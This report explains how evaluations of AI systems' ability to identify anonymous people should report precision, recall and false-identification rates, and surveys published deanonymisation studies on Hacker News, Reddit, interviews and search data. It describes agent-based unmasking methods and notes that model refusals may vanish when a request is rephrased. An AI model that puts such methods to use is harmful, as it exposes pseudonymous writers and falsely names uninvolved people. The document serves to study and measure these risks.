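# How dangerous capability evaluations should report identification accuracy under realistic base rates

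## What it means to test whether an AI system can identify people

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how well an AI model performs a task that could help somebody do serious harm. The usual subjects are hacking, persuasion, biological engineering and self-replication, which *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives as examples. AI developers mostly run these tests in-house, typically on a version of the model without its safety training, and publish the main results in a system card, a document that describes the model. Some less familiar evaluations test whether a model can name the author of an anonymous text or pick out the members of a group.

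A test of whether an AI system can identify people measures what the model could contribute to harm, not the harm done. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a "misuse path", the sequence of steps from access to the model to a harmful outcome. The paper notes that whether harm follows also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls the failure of benchmark results alone to predict real-world risk an "evaluation gap". For identification, much of that gap comes from how the tester chose the people to look for, and simple arithmetic can show how large it is.

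Identification is a misuse risk because many people write under a pseudonym to avoid being found by someone in particular. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) describe governments that link the accounts of dissidents and journalists to real names, stalkers who look for the anonymous accounts of people they know, and fraudsters who profile their targets to make scams more convincing. They argue that language models change the cost of this work more than the skill it takes. A good investigator would recognise the same clues, but their system processed each profile for one to four dollars.

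Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, recount that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. The operators had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool designed to identify human rights demonstrations. The case concerns monitoring protests, and in their account nobody unmasked an anonymous writer, so it is better evidence of demand for help with surveillance than of what the model could do.

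Identification also differs from most other dangerous capabilities because its errors can harm uninvolved people. A wrong answer about a pathogen mostly wastes the time of the person who asked, but a wrong identification usually names someone with no connection to the matter, and in police work it can lead to a wrongful arrest. A test therefore has to count errors as carefully as successes.

### Four tasks

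People use "identification" loosely for four tasks that call for different tests.

Inferring an attribute means estimating a property of the writer from the text, such as their city, occupation or income bracket. Each attribute fits many people, so a model that gets the occupation right nine times in ten may still have thousands of candidates left. In combination, though, attributes can identify someone. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's classic result that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) draw the line between attribute inference and identification at the point where the system has to combine such clues, narrow down the candidates and commit to one individual.

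Linking two accounts means deciding that the same person runs both. Neither account has to show a real name. For example, one could be a person's regular pseudonymous account and the other a throwaway they use for medical questions. If one account does show a real name, the link reveals who owns the other. A search can also start from the named account, as when a stalker knows who someone is and wants to find their anonymous accounts.

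Naming a person means going from the anonymous material to a real-world identity. Most people think of this task when they hear that an AI system can "deanonymise" somebody, and it may involve both of the tasks above.

Flagging members of a group differs from the other tasks because it can do harm without breaking anyone's anonymity. The operator already has a population of accounts, phone numbers or faces and wants to know which of them belong to, say, a protest movement. Hussain and Vincent give the example of SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that analysed the communication metadata of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. The main error to worry about in this task is flagging someone who doesn't belong to the group. A camera that compares every passing face with a watchlist falls between flagging and identification,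 because it attaches a name to each person it flags.

### One hundred queries, counted by hand

A small invented test of the naming task illustrates the basic measures. A tester collects 100 anonymous forum profiles and asks a system to find each writer among 10,000 named professional profiles. Each forum profile is a *query*. The 10,000 named profiles are the *candidate pool*, and its size is written N. Of the 100 forum writers, 75 have a profile in the pool, so their queries have a true match. The other 25 have no profile there. The share of queries that have a true match is the *match prevalence*, written π, which is 75% in this test.

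For each query the system either gives one name or names nobody, which researchers also call abstaining. For the 25 writers outside the pool, naming nobody is the only right answer. Suppose the results come out like this:

| | Right person named | Wrong person named | Nobody named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query has a true match | 45 | 3 | 27 | 75 |
| Query has no true match | impossible | 2 | 23 | 25 |
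| All queries | 45 | 5 | 50 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of queries with a true match for which the system names the right person. Here it is 45 out of 75, or 60%. The *wrong-person rate* is the share of those same queries for which the system names somebody else, here 3 out of 75, or 4%. The system named nobody in the remaining 27.

The *false-identification rate*, calculated from the second row, is the share of queries without a true match for which the system names anyone. Any name it gives for these queries is wrong. Here the rate is 2 out of 25, or 8%.

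*Precision* is the share of the names given that are right. The system gave 50 names and 45 of them were right, so precision is 90%. Unlike the other three measures, precision uses both rows of the table, so it depends on how many queries of each kind the tester included. If the tester had used only the 75 writers with a match, the same system would have given 48 names, 45 of them right, and precision would have been about 94%.

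Somebody who posts under a pseudonym and fears exposure would want to know the system's recall, while somebody whose name it has just produced, and anybody deciding whether to act on that name, needs its precision. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for both purposes. The system answered 68 of the 100 queries correctly, counting the 23 correct abstentions, but a system that never named anybody would score 25 on this test and 99 if only one of the 100 queries had a match.

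Most systems attach a score or a stated confidence to each name, and the tester sets a threshold below which the system names nobody. A higher threshold generally raises precision but lowers recall, so researchers often report the two together, as in "recall at 90% precision". Recall measured at one threshold and precision measured at another don't show how the system would perform at any single setting.

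All of these counts require *ground truth*, reliable knowledge of who each query belongs to. Testers seldom have it for people who are truly anonymous. Lermen and colleagues instead took people who had publicly linked their accounts and hid the link, and they acknowledge that such people are probably easier to find than most.

Biometrics, the field that recognises people by face, fingerprint or gait, uses other names for the same quantities. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a report of the US standards institute NIST, describe searches as with or without a "mate", meaning a true match in the database. Their false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the false-identification rate above. Their miss rate, if only the top candidate counts, includes both the 27 abstentions and the three wrong names, which makes 30 out of 75, or 40%. Lermen and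 colleagues use FMR for the wrong-person rate, but in the NIST report FMR refers to the comparison of a single pair of images. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, note that there is no standard terminology for face identification when the person may not be in the database.

### Two meanings of "open"

Descriptions of identification tests often call them "open", and the word covers two unrelated properties.

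In an *open-web test*, the system searches the internet instead of a fixed pool, so nobody can say exactly what N is. *Closed-world* and *open-world* tests differ in whom the tester asks the system to find. In a closed-world test, every query has a true match that the system could find, while in an open-world test, some queries have no true match, like the 25 in the second row of the table.

Biometrics researchers use "open-set" and "closed-set" for much the same distinction, which they apply to systems as well as tests. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026) describes closed-set identification as returning the highest-scoring candidate, whereas open-set identification can reject the query. A tester may let a system abstain in a closed-world test, but every abstention then counts as a miss because every query has a correct match.

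A test can be open in the web sense but closed in the world sense, as in one of the best-known results. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn page in their public biography. They removed the directly identifying details, then gave an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take several steps on its own) a description of each person and access to web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and named nobody in 86 cases; one profile is missing from the published counts. Recall was 67%, and precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%.

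The search was about as open as a search can be, but the test included only people who had a public professional page under their real name, so π was 100%. The second row of the table is therefore empty. The experiment could not measure this false-identification rate because no query in the test could have produced a false identification of that kind. This is easy to miss because the paper's abstract uses "closed-world" for its later experiments on fixed databases, which suggests that the web experiment was open-world.

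The NIST tests have the reverse combination, a closed pool and an open world. Grother and colleagues searched fixed databases of up to 12 million faces, using 154,549 photographs of people who were in the database and 331,254 of people who were not, so π was about 32%.

Ko and colleagues ran one test that was closed in both senses and one that was open at least in the web sense. In the first, they gave agents a pool of 1,000 anonymous film-rating histories, exactly one of which was the right answer each time. In the second, they gave an agent web access and 40 search histories from a notorious release of logs by the internet company AOL. Nobody knows how many of those 40 people could be traced, so they reported only the number of names they could confirm against public evidence, which was ten. That count shows that identification is possible, but calculating recall would also require the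 number of traceable people, and calculating precision would require the number of wrong names.

The AOL case also shows that a query on the open web can have no match even though a real person wrote it, because there may be no public material from which a system could establish that person's name. For example, a retired nurse might have no professional page and no public record of the hobbies she writes about. The agent should then name nobody, but if it tends to settle for the best candidate it can find, it will name some other retired nurse.

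Outside a test, nobody can set π, and often nobody knows it. Pangelinan and colleagues point out that an investigator with a surveillance image can't know beforehand whether the person is in the database. Grother and colleagues expect the chance of a match to be low when cameras check crowds against a watchlist, but think it may be high when police investigate a hotel room theft that could be an inside job. The Hacker News agent was right in 90% of the cases in which it named somebody, but everybody in that test had a public page to find. The test didn't measure how many of the agent's names would be right if somebody ran it on anonymous accounts picked at random.

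## What published tests of language models have measured

Researchers rarely know who truly anonymous people are, so they have mostly tested systems on people who were open about their identity or on text written for the test. Others have run tests without known answers and checked the names by hand. Published success rates range from about 0.1% to 99%, and much of that variation comes from differences in whom the researchers looked for and how they checked the answers.

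### Hiding a link that people had made public

Lermen and colleagues had a language model edit the descriptions for the Hacker News experiment, in which the agent restored 226 of 338 hidden links. The model deleted details that would lead a web search straight to the owner, such as personal websites, usernames on other platforms and code repositories. It kept employers, universities, rough ages, hobbies and even the names of colleagues, because none of those points to one person by itself.

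The researchers built two smaller tests on Reddit in much the same way. One covered 25 people who posted in academic communities under usernames that revealed their real names. The agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly. The other covered 36 people who had posted their own LinkedIn page in a careers community for software engineers to get advice on their CV. The agent named nine correctly and one wrongly, and gave no answer for 26. The researchers think career posts contain little that distinguishes one engineer from another once the direct identifiers are removed.

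A larger experiment worked in the other direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching for each person's account in a fixed pool of about 89,000 active Hacker News users. Every profile had a matching account in the pool, and the researchers edited the biographies of these target accounts as before. At 99% precision, the best version of the system had a recall of 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for an older technique that the researchers adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings.

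A recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct names, so 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones. One error more or less would shift the threshold, which may be why the paper reports a recall of 33.0% in a separate analysis with the same pool size and precision. At 90% precision the two analyses nearly agree, with recalls of 54% and 55%.

### Splitting one history in two

Few people link their accounts openly, so Lermen and colleagues also used a method that works for any active account. They split one person's posts into two parts, treated the parts as separate profiles and tested whether the system could match them. The correct match is known for certain because both parts came from the same account.

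The first division separated each person's posts by community. The researchers collected 9,781 people who had written in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller film forums during 2024. Each person's posts in the main forum served as the query and the rest as the candidate. The system did much worse on this division, with 8.5% recall at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. Nearly half of these people had mentioned only one film in both places. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for them and 48.1% for people with ten or more films in common. The researchers had excluded everyone whose two sets of posts shared no film, so even the 8.5% figure leaves out the hardest cases.

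The second division was by time. Each query contained a person's earlier comments and each candidate later ones, with a gap of at least a year between them. There were 5,000 queries and 10,000 candidates, and half the candidates were decoys with no matching query. At 99% precision, the full system still matched about a third of the queries. All of these people were heavy users, with at least 200 comments over at least three years.

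The researchers acknowledge that two parts of one account probably resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. For example, someone who opens a throwaway account to ask about an illness has good reason not to mention their favourite films there.

### Synthetic interviews about real people

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, had a language model write the text. They began with 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit question-and-answer forum, and had linked to web pages about themselves. One model collected facts from those pages, and another then wrote an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. The format copies 1,250 real interviews that the AI developer Anthropic published in December 2025. Thirty volunteers who tried to tell the synthetic interviews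 from the real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers tested 15 configurations of language models, most of them with web search, and blocked search results from r/IAmA itself. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews.

This accuracy figure is generous because a system could offer several names for one interview, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if any of them was right. Between 18% and 45% of all the names that the six strongest configurations offered were right, before any filtering by the systems' stated confidence.

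Everyone in the test had a public page, so match prevalence was 100%. The interview text was also based on pages that a search could find. The writing model was instructed to include as many of the collected facts as a natural conversation allowed, and about half of them appeared in the interviews, either explicitly or by implication. A real interviewee has no reason to draw on their own web page in this way.

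### Who ends up in the samples

More than half of the 822 people were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors. Without web search, three models named between 15% and 28% of the 822 from what they had learned in training. A model seems unlikely to match that rate for randomly chosen members of the public.

Selecting interviews by difficulty can affect scores just as much. To compare defences, Wen and Li chose 143 interviews from those that at least one system had already solved. The model Kimi K3 scored between 47% and 48.3% on the full set and 97.2% on this subset. The selection suits a test of defences, where interviews that no system can solve are of no use, but the 97.2% would be badly misleading as a measure of capability.

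Lermen and colleagues accept that people who link their accounts openly are easier to find. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to real use, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about an average profile than about one in the test.

The paper's own web tests give limited support for a stable error rate. The agent named the wrong person for 3% of the career posters, 7% of the Hacker News users and 20% of the academics. The Reddit samples are tiny, so chance could account for some of the difference.

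The breakdown by occupation in Wen and Li is more favourable to the argument. When only high-confidence names are counted, average recall was 51% for professors and 6% for actors, and 90% of the names given for professors were right, compared with 48% for actors. That works out to about six confident wrong names per hundred interviews in each group. The error rate therefore carried over from professors to actors, but precision still fell by almost half because the systems gave far fewer right names for actors.

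A precision of 90% applies to a new population only if the rate of wrong names stays stable and the system gives about as many right names as in the original test. Every professor and actor in that sample had a true match, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a system names somebody when the right person can't be found.

### Interviews without an answer key

The real interviews seem to be better evidence than synthetic ones, because ordinary professionals gave them and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. But nobody outside the company has a list of the interviewees.

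Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used the 125 interviews with scientists. A model selected the 24 that mentioned a published work. An agent then searched the web for that work and rated its confidence in each candidate. Its confidence was "very high" in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the interviews with the publications. Some of the six involved a thesis, which has a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the possible interviewees to those authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

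The six identifications are 25% of the 24 interviews, or 5% of the 125. Neither figure measures recall because, as with the AOL logs, nobody knows how many of these people could be identified.

Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise with their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers rejected two of them because details in the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. They reported 82% precision but said they could not fully verify it. Ko and colleagues also made six identifications among the scientists. They could not tell whether these were the same six as Li's because neither group disclosed names.

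Even careful checking by hand can confirm the wrong person, because the reader compares the proposed person with the same transcript the agent used to find that person. The comparison weeds out poor matches, but if the real interviewee was a colleague in the same laboratory who worked on the same project, the wrong name could pass every check.

Wen and Li ran a search over all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced 124 confident answers, of which 61 named a person. In 60 others, the system had found Anthropic's dataset on the web and gave that as its answer, and in the remaining three it had found a business. The researchers then repeated the searches and counted a match as verified if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, at least twice with high confidence. This left 43 verified matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

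Repetition filters out names that turn up by luck in a single search, but not mistakes that the system makes every time. The count also depends on the procedure. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), from the same research group, reports 53 re-identifiable interviews among the same 1,250. Its criterion also included cases where the search had narrowed the candidates to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors.

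The 48% on synthetic interviews and the 3.4% on real ones were measured too differently to show that the synthetic test exaggerates the danger fourteenfold. A synthetic interview counted as solved if any of the offered names was right, whereas a real one needed the same name to recur with high confidence. The 48% also comes from the best of 15 configurations, while a smaller model was used for most of the work on the real interviews. Some of the 43 identifications from real interviews may be wrong, and an unknown number of correct ones may have been excluded because the name did not recur.

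The largest difference is probably in how many interviewees could be found at all. Every synthetic interviewee had a public page, but the share of real ones with a findable identity is unknown. If only 90 of the 1,250 were findable, a system with a recall of 48% would name 43 of them, and the two results would match. If 500 were findable, the same 43 would mean a recall below 9%.

### Ability and willingness

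InferLink, a benchmark that Ko and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether a model links records to people even when nobody asks it to. Each case has two invented tables of ten records, with exactly one person in both. The user makes one of three requests: an ordinary business analysis, the names of people who appear in both tables, or the anonymous record of a customer whose identifier the user provides. The benchmark pairs each request with 60 pairs of tables, for a total of 180 cases.

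During the ordinary analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 linked the person in 13% of cases and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 in 77%. When the user asked for the link, GPT-5 made it in 85% of cases and Claude 4.5 in more than 90%. Each table had ten records and an overlap was guaranteed, so these figures reflect the models' willingness to make the link more than their ability to find one person among many. The researchers left cases with several near-identical people for later work.

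Their test on 1,000 film-rating histories comes closer to measuring skill. GPT-5 matched a few ratings, with slightly altered scores and dates, to the right history in 79% of cases when it had two ratings and 99% when it had eight, the highest success rate in any of these studies.

If a system can decline to answer, its accuracy on a test depends on its willingness as well as its ability. When Wen and Li told the systems not to identify anybody, two of them dropped to 0% accuracy on the subset of 143 interviews, although one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had retrieved material containing the right name in 62% of cases. Lermen and colleagues report the 22 interviews in which their agent named nobody as "refusals or abstentions", without separating the two. The distinction matters because abstaining when the evidence is weak protects people from false accusations, while a refusal on principle may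 disappear as soon as somebody rephrases the request.

### A search for 98,501 people in Google's data

The lowest success rate comes from a test in the autumn of 2026. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, and in July 2026 the European Commission specified how Alphabet must anonymise it. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to break that anonymisation in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*. In a motivated intruder test, a team tries to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data using the means available to a competent, determined outsider.

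The data consisted of fragments of at most three related searches. Each fragment included the day, region, language and type of device, but nothing that tied it to a user. A team of six collected public details about 98,501 named people in six countries, most of them from the programmes of conferences and other events. The team then used Google's Gemini models to help look for searches that these people might have made. Like the LinkedIn experiment, this test started with known people and looked for them in anonymous material, but here nobody knew which of the targets were in the data.

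The team submitted 1,972 suspected matches to Google, which compared them with the names on the accounts. Google confirmed 93 and rejected 1,118. It could not confirm or reject the other 761, in some cases because the searcher had not signed in. The 93 confirmed people are 0.094% of the 98,501.

| Suspected matches | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 93 |
| Rejected | 1,118 |
| Unsettled | 761 |
| Total | 1,972 |

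For every confirmed match, there were 21 suspected matches, 12 of which were rejected. The researchers estimated that 5.7% of submissions were correct, with a range of 4.7% to 7.7% depending on how the unsettled cases are treated. If all 761 unsettled matches were right, the share of targets identified would rise to 0.867%, which the researchers consider an exaggeration. They also counted a submission as correct if Google confirmed only one of its fragments, so even a confirmed person could have a stranger's searches attached to their name.

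Human review helped only a little. Of the matches a team member had reviewed, 11.3% were right, compared with 5.2% of those sent to Google without review, although the two workflows also had different targets. Reviewers rated their confidence in 58 matches as four or five out of five, but Google confirmed only 16 reviewed matches in all. Even if all 16 were among those 58, Google confirmed fewer than three in ten of these high-confidence matches. This result calls for caution about the hand-checked interviews too, though a scientist's account of a research project gives a reader far more to compare than a few searches do.

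The intruders' test was the only one of these in which the targets might be missing from the data and someone with access to the account names checked the matches. Most of the matches that Google could confirm or rule out were wrong. This does not show that the 90% precision on Hacker News was wrong, because the Hacker News agent had summaries of whole posting histories, while the intruders had fragments that Alphabet had deliberately stripped. The intruders also submitted low-confidence matches, and a stricter cut-off would probably have raised their precision.

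People without such tools also make many mistakes. d'Entremont and colleagues describe a test on results from the 2021 census of England and Wales in which staff made 81 identification claims, mostly about their own family and friends, and only 40 were correct.

Alphabet paid for the study on Google's data, supplied the computing environment and checked the matches. The researchers state that it had no other part in the design or analysis. Alphabet has to hand the data to competitors, so evidence that the anonymisation fails would help it argue for tighter limits. It had already tested an earlier version of the Commission's measures and reported identifying several people in under two hours, though the Commission disputed how realistic the test was. The low rate in the new study does not support its case for tighter limits, although the paper's other criticisms of the Commission's measures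 might. The study's reliance on Google to check the matches is a more serious limitation. Google returned only totals for batches of ten or more matches, so nobody outside the company can verify the 93 or look into the 761.

The researchers call the risk of re-identification insignificant because 0.094% is below the 0.47% threshold they had set in advance from existing standards and assumptions. That comparison counts only the people the team identified correctly. It leaves out the 1,118 matches that Google rejected, though in real use each would have attributed someone else's searches to a named person.

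### Which tests measured false identifications

Only Lermen and colleagues measured a false-identification rate, in their Reddit test over time. They added 5,000 queries from people who had no second profile in the pool, and used the result to estimate precision at other match prevalences. They did this only for two simpler versions of their system. The strongest version ranks all its proposed matches against one another, so its scores change with the mix of queries. In the table, "unknown" means that the number of queries with a true match is not known, so a false-identification rate cannot be calculated.

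| Test | Queries | Pool | Match prevalence | Source of the right answers | False-identification rate measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News agent | 338 | Open web | 100% | Link that the user had published | No |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit agents | 25 and 36 | Open web | 100% | Real name or link that the user had published | No |
| Lermen and colleagues, LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | About 89,000 | 100% | Link that the user had published | No |
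| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit by community | 9,781 | 9,781 | 100% | One account split in two | No |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit over time | 5,000, plus 5,000 without a match | 10,000 | 100%, or 50% with the added queries | One account split in two | Yes, for two simpler versions |
| Lermen and colleagues, real interviews | 33 | Open web | Unknown | Judgement of the researchers | No |
| Li, real interviews | 24 | Open web | Unknown | Judgement of the researcher | No |
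| Wen and Li, synthetic interviews | 822 | Open web | 100% | Interviews written about known people | No |
| Wen and Li, real interviews | 1,250 | Open web | Unknown | Same name in repeated runs | No |
| Ko and colleagues, InferLink | 180 | 10 records | 100% | Invented tables | No |
| d'Entremont and colleagues, search data | 98,501 | Search data from six countries | Unknown | Account names, checked by Google | No |

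## Why precision falls when most people have no match

Precision depends on both the system and the people the tester asks it to find. A short formula separates the two effects and shows that a system's precision can fall from 90% when everyone has a match to a few per cent when matches are rare.

### From counts to a formula

Suppose a tester gives a system M queries that have a true match and U queries that have none. The names it gives fall into three groups:

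- right names: M × recall
- wrong names for people who do have a match: M × wrong-person rate
- names for people who have no match, all of them wrong: U × false-identification rate

Precision is the number of right names divided by the number of all names. Dividing every count by the total number of queries, M + U, turns M into the match prevalence π and U into 1 − π:

> precision = π × recall / (π × recall + π × wrong-person rate + (1 − π) × false-identification rate)

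The invented test of 100 forum profiles had a prevalence of 75%, a recall of 60%, a wrong-person rate of 4% and a false-identification rate of 8%. The formula gives a precision of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.03 + 0.02), or 90%, which agrees with the count. Suppose the same system is used on a population in which one person in ten has a match. Recall, the wrong-person rate and the false-identification rate stay the same, but precision drops to 44%. If one person in a hundred has a match, precision is 7%.

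Lermen and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix to their paper. An equivalent version comes from research on website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper tries to work out from the pattern of encrypted traffic which web page somebody is visiting. Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, replaced π with a ratio r, the number of cases without a match for every case with one:

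> precision = recall / (recall + wrong-person rate + r × false-identification rate)

In this form, the ratio r multiplies only the false-identification rate. r is 9 when one query in ten has a match, 99 when one in a hundred does, and 9,999 when one in ten thousand does. An error rate that hardly matters in a balanced test can therefore produce far more false identifications than correct ones when matches are rare. Wang gives the example of a boy who spots every wolf but also cries wolf on 20% of the days when there is none. If a wolf appears once every 46 days, he raises nine false alarms for each real one, so his precision is 10% despite perfect recall.

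Researchers in that field now often state the prevalence next to the precision. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, report a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 92.2% "at a 9% base rate". To work out the precision at another base rate, a reader would also need separate error rates for confusions between monitored pages and for false alarms about unmonitored pages. If all the errors were confusions between monitored pages, precision would stay at 95.6% however rare visits to those pages became, but if all were false alarms, it would fall to about 18% with a thousand unmonitored visits for each monitored one.

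### What a closed-world test leaves unknown

In a closed-world test π is 1, so the last term of the formula is zero and precision becomes recall / (recall + wrong-person rate). The test measures both of these but not the false-identification rate, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Biometrics researchers have long treated this as a matter of definition. *Face Identification and Clustering* (2017) notes that the rate "cannot be computed in closed-set identification". *Found a good match* (2018), a paper on iris recognition, uses separate names for returning the wrong person when the right one is enrolled and returning anybody when the right one is not enrolled.

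Closed-world precision excludes people who have no match, and any name the system gives for them is wrong. It is therefore the highest precision the system can reach in a population that includes such people, if its recall and wrong-person rate stay the same.

The Hacker News agent's results show how far actual precision could fall below the ceiling. The agent correctly identified 226 of 338 people (a recall of 0.67) and named the wrong person for 25 (a wrong-person rate of 0.074). The table combines these rates with four possible false-identification rates.

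| Assumed false-identification rate | What the assumption means | Precision if everybody has a match | Precision if 10% have one | Precision if 1% have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent never names anybody when there is no match | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.074 | It gives a wrong name as often as it did for people with a match | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.225 | It gives a wrong name as often as it did when it failed to find the right person (25 of 111 cases) | 90% | 24% | 3% |
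| 0.743 | It gives a name as often as it did in the test (251 of 338 cases) | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |

All four rates are assumptions. The experiment measured none of them, and the published 90% fits every one equally well.

If 10% of a thousand anonymous accounts had a match, and the agent named somebody for 7.4% of the accounts without one, it would give 67 right names and 74 wrong ones. Seven of the wrong names would be for accounts with a match and 67 for accounts without. If 1% of accounts had a match, the agent would have to name somebody for fewer than about six in every thousand accounts without a match to be right more often than wrong.

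To judge which assumption is more realistic, suppose somebody deleted every public trace of the same 338 people and ran the agent again. It would probably misidentify the same 25 people, because the misleading candidates would still be there, and it would probably still name nobody for the same 86. The rate of wrong names would stay at 0.074 only if the agent also named nobody for all 226 people it had identified correctly. If it named somebody else in 22.5% of those 226 cases, as it did when it missed the right person in the test, the rate would be 0.225.

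For these people, 0.074 is close to the best case. Real people without a public page might be different. Someone who leaves few traces under their own name may also reveal less under a pseudonym, so the agent might abstain more often. But nobody can determine this from the 338 results.

### Does a low rate of wrong guesses carry over?

Spelled out, the argument of Lermen and colleagues that wrong guesses should be no more common in real use goes like this:

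1. People whose identity a researcher can check have mostly not tried to hide it, so they are easier to find than average, and the test may overstate recall.
2. A well-calibrated attacker (one whose confidence matches how often it is right) gives no name when the evidence is weak.
3. Such an attacker therefore has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average internet profile than about a test profile.
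4. So the rate of wrong guesses, unlike recall, carries over to real attacks.
5. The attacks in the paper have a very low rate of wrong guesses, so any name they return is likely to be right, whatever the setting.

The premise about easier profiles is hard to dispute. The others need more care.

Whether an attacker is well calibrated depends on the model and the available evidence. Wen and Li ran several models on their synthetic interviews with and without web search. Removing search is a rough stand-in for targeting a person with little online presence, because in both cases there is less evidence to use. Without search, Kimi K3 marked fewer of its names as high-confidence, as a well-calibrated attacker should. The share fell from 21.1% to 6.5%, and more than 93% of those names were still right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash marked 60.5% of its names as high-confidence, up from 14.9%, while the precision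 of its "very high" names fell from 99% to 55%. An attacker using DeepSeek would therefore have made many more confident mistakes when evidence was scarce.

The inference about average profiles also conflates two kinds of wrong guess. In a test where everybody has a match, a wrong guess can only mean choosing somebody else over the right person. On the open internet, many wrong guesses will be about people who have no match. When a match exists, a system that finds it can't also name the wrong person for that query, so a low wrong-person rate in the test may come from good judgement about when to abstain or from finding most of the matches.

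The cleanest way to distinguish these would be to run the same queries twice, once with the right person present and once with that person removed. None of the identification tests described so far did this, but two recent studies did the equivalent with factual questions.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In one version the correct answer was among the choices, and in the other the researchers replaced it with another wrong answer. A model that could detect that no choice was correct should have abstained far more often in the second version. On average, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points. The rise was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never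 abstained when the correct answer was available, and it picked a wrong answer at least 89% of the time when it was not.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested a situation closer to that of an identification agent. They gave models a search tool covering 21 million Wikipedia passages and asked them 557 questions, then deleted the passages that contained the answers and asked again. The tool still returned its best remaining passages, much as a web search for an untraceable nurse returns pages about other nurses. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on no more than 2% of the questions whose answers had been deleted, got about half of them wrong, and answered most of the others correctly from memory. The share of wrong answers was at least 7 percentage points higher than with the passages in place. Across all the models, 65% of the wrong answers contained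 words copied from an irrelevant retrieved passage.

These are analogies, and they probably exaggerate the problem for a careful attacker. The Hacker News agent named nobody in a quarter of its cases, so it abstained far more readily than Opus did on these questions. Instructions also affect how often a model abstains. When Chandradevan and colleagues told Opus to answer "unknown" unless it had supporting evidence, it abstained on about a fifth of the questions with deleted answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, a message from the search tool that it had found nothing reliable worked much better. It raised their average abstention rate from 24% to 84%, but had little effect on Opus. No web search engine can give such a message reliably about a person, because it can't detect that the right person is missing.

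Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench* on questions that included unanswerable ones. They found that training a model to reason made it worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Those models have since been replaced, but the result is another reason to doubt that a more capable attacker will automatically be better calibrated.

The wrong-person rate therefore probably understates the false-identification rate. The size of the gap will vary with the model, the instructions and the search tool, so a tester has to measure it for each system.

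Even if the argument is right up to its fourth step, and the agent gives a wrong name for 7.4% of all profiles whether or not they have a match, the conclusion doesn't follow. That same assumption gives a precision of 47% at a prevalence of 10% and 8% at a prevalence of 1%. Out of every thousand profiles, the agent names about 74 wrongly at any prevalence, while the number it names correctly falls from 669 at a prevalence of 100% to 67 at 10% and 7 at 1%. When matches become a hundred times rarer, precision falls unless wrong names also become a hundred times rarer.

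The same thing happens if recall falls instead of prevalence, as it did from professors to actors. Recall may also be lower in real use, as acknowledged in the argument itself.

### Keeping precision high by naming fewer people

Lermen and colleagues describe a prevalence of 100% as a best case for the attacker and note that when matches are very rare, any guess is probably wrong. They also ran an experiment to measure how much this matters.

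The researchers used the Reddit test over time, with its 5,000 added queries that had no match. Recall and the wrong-person rate depend only on the people with a match, and the false-identification rate depends only on the others. The researchers could therefore measure the three rates once and use the formula to calculate precision at any prevalence. For each prevalence, they looked for the confidence threshold that would keep precision at 90% and recorded the recall at that threshold.

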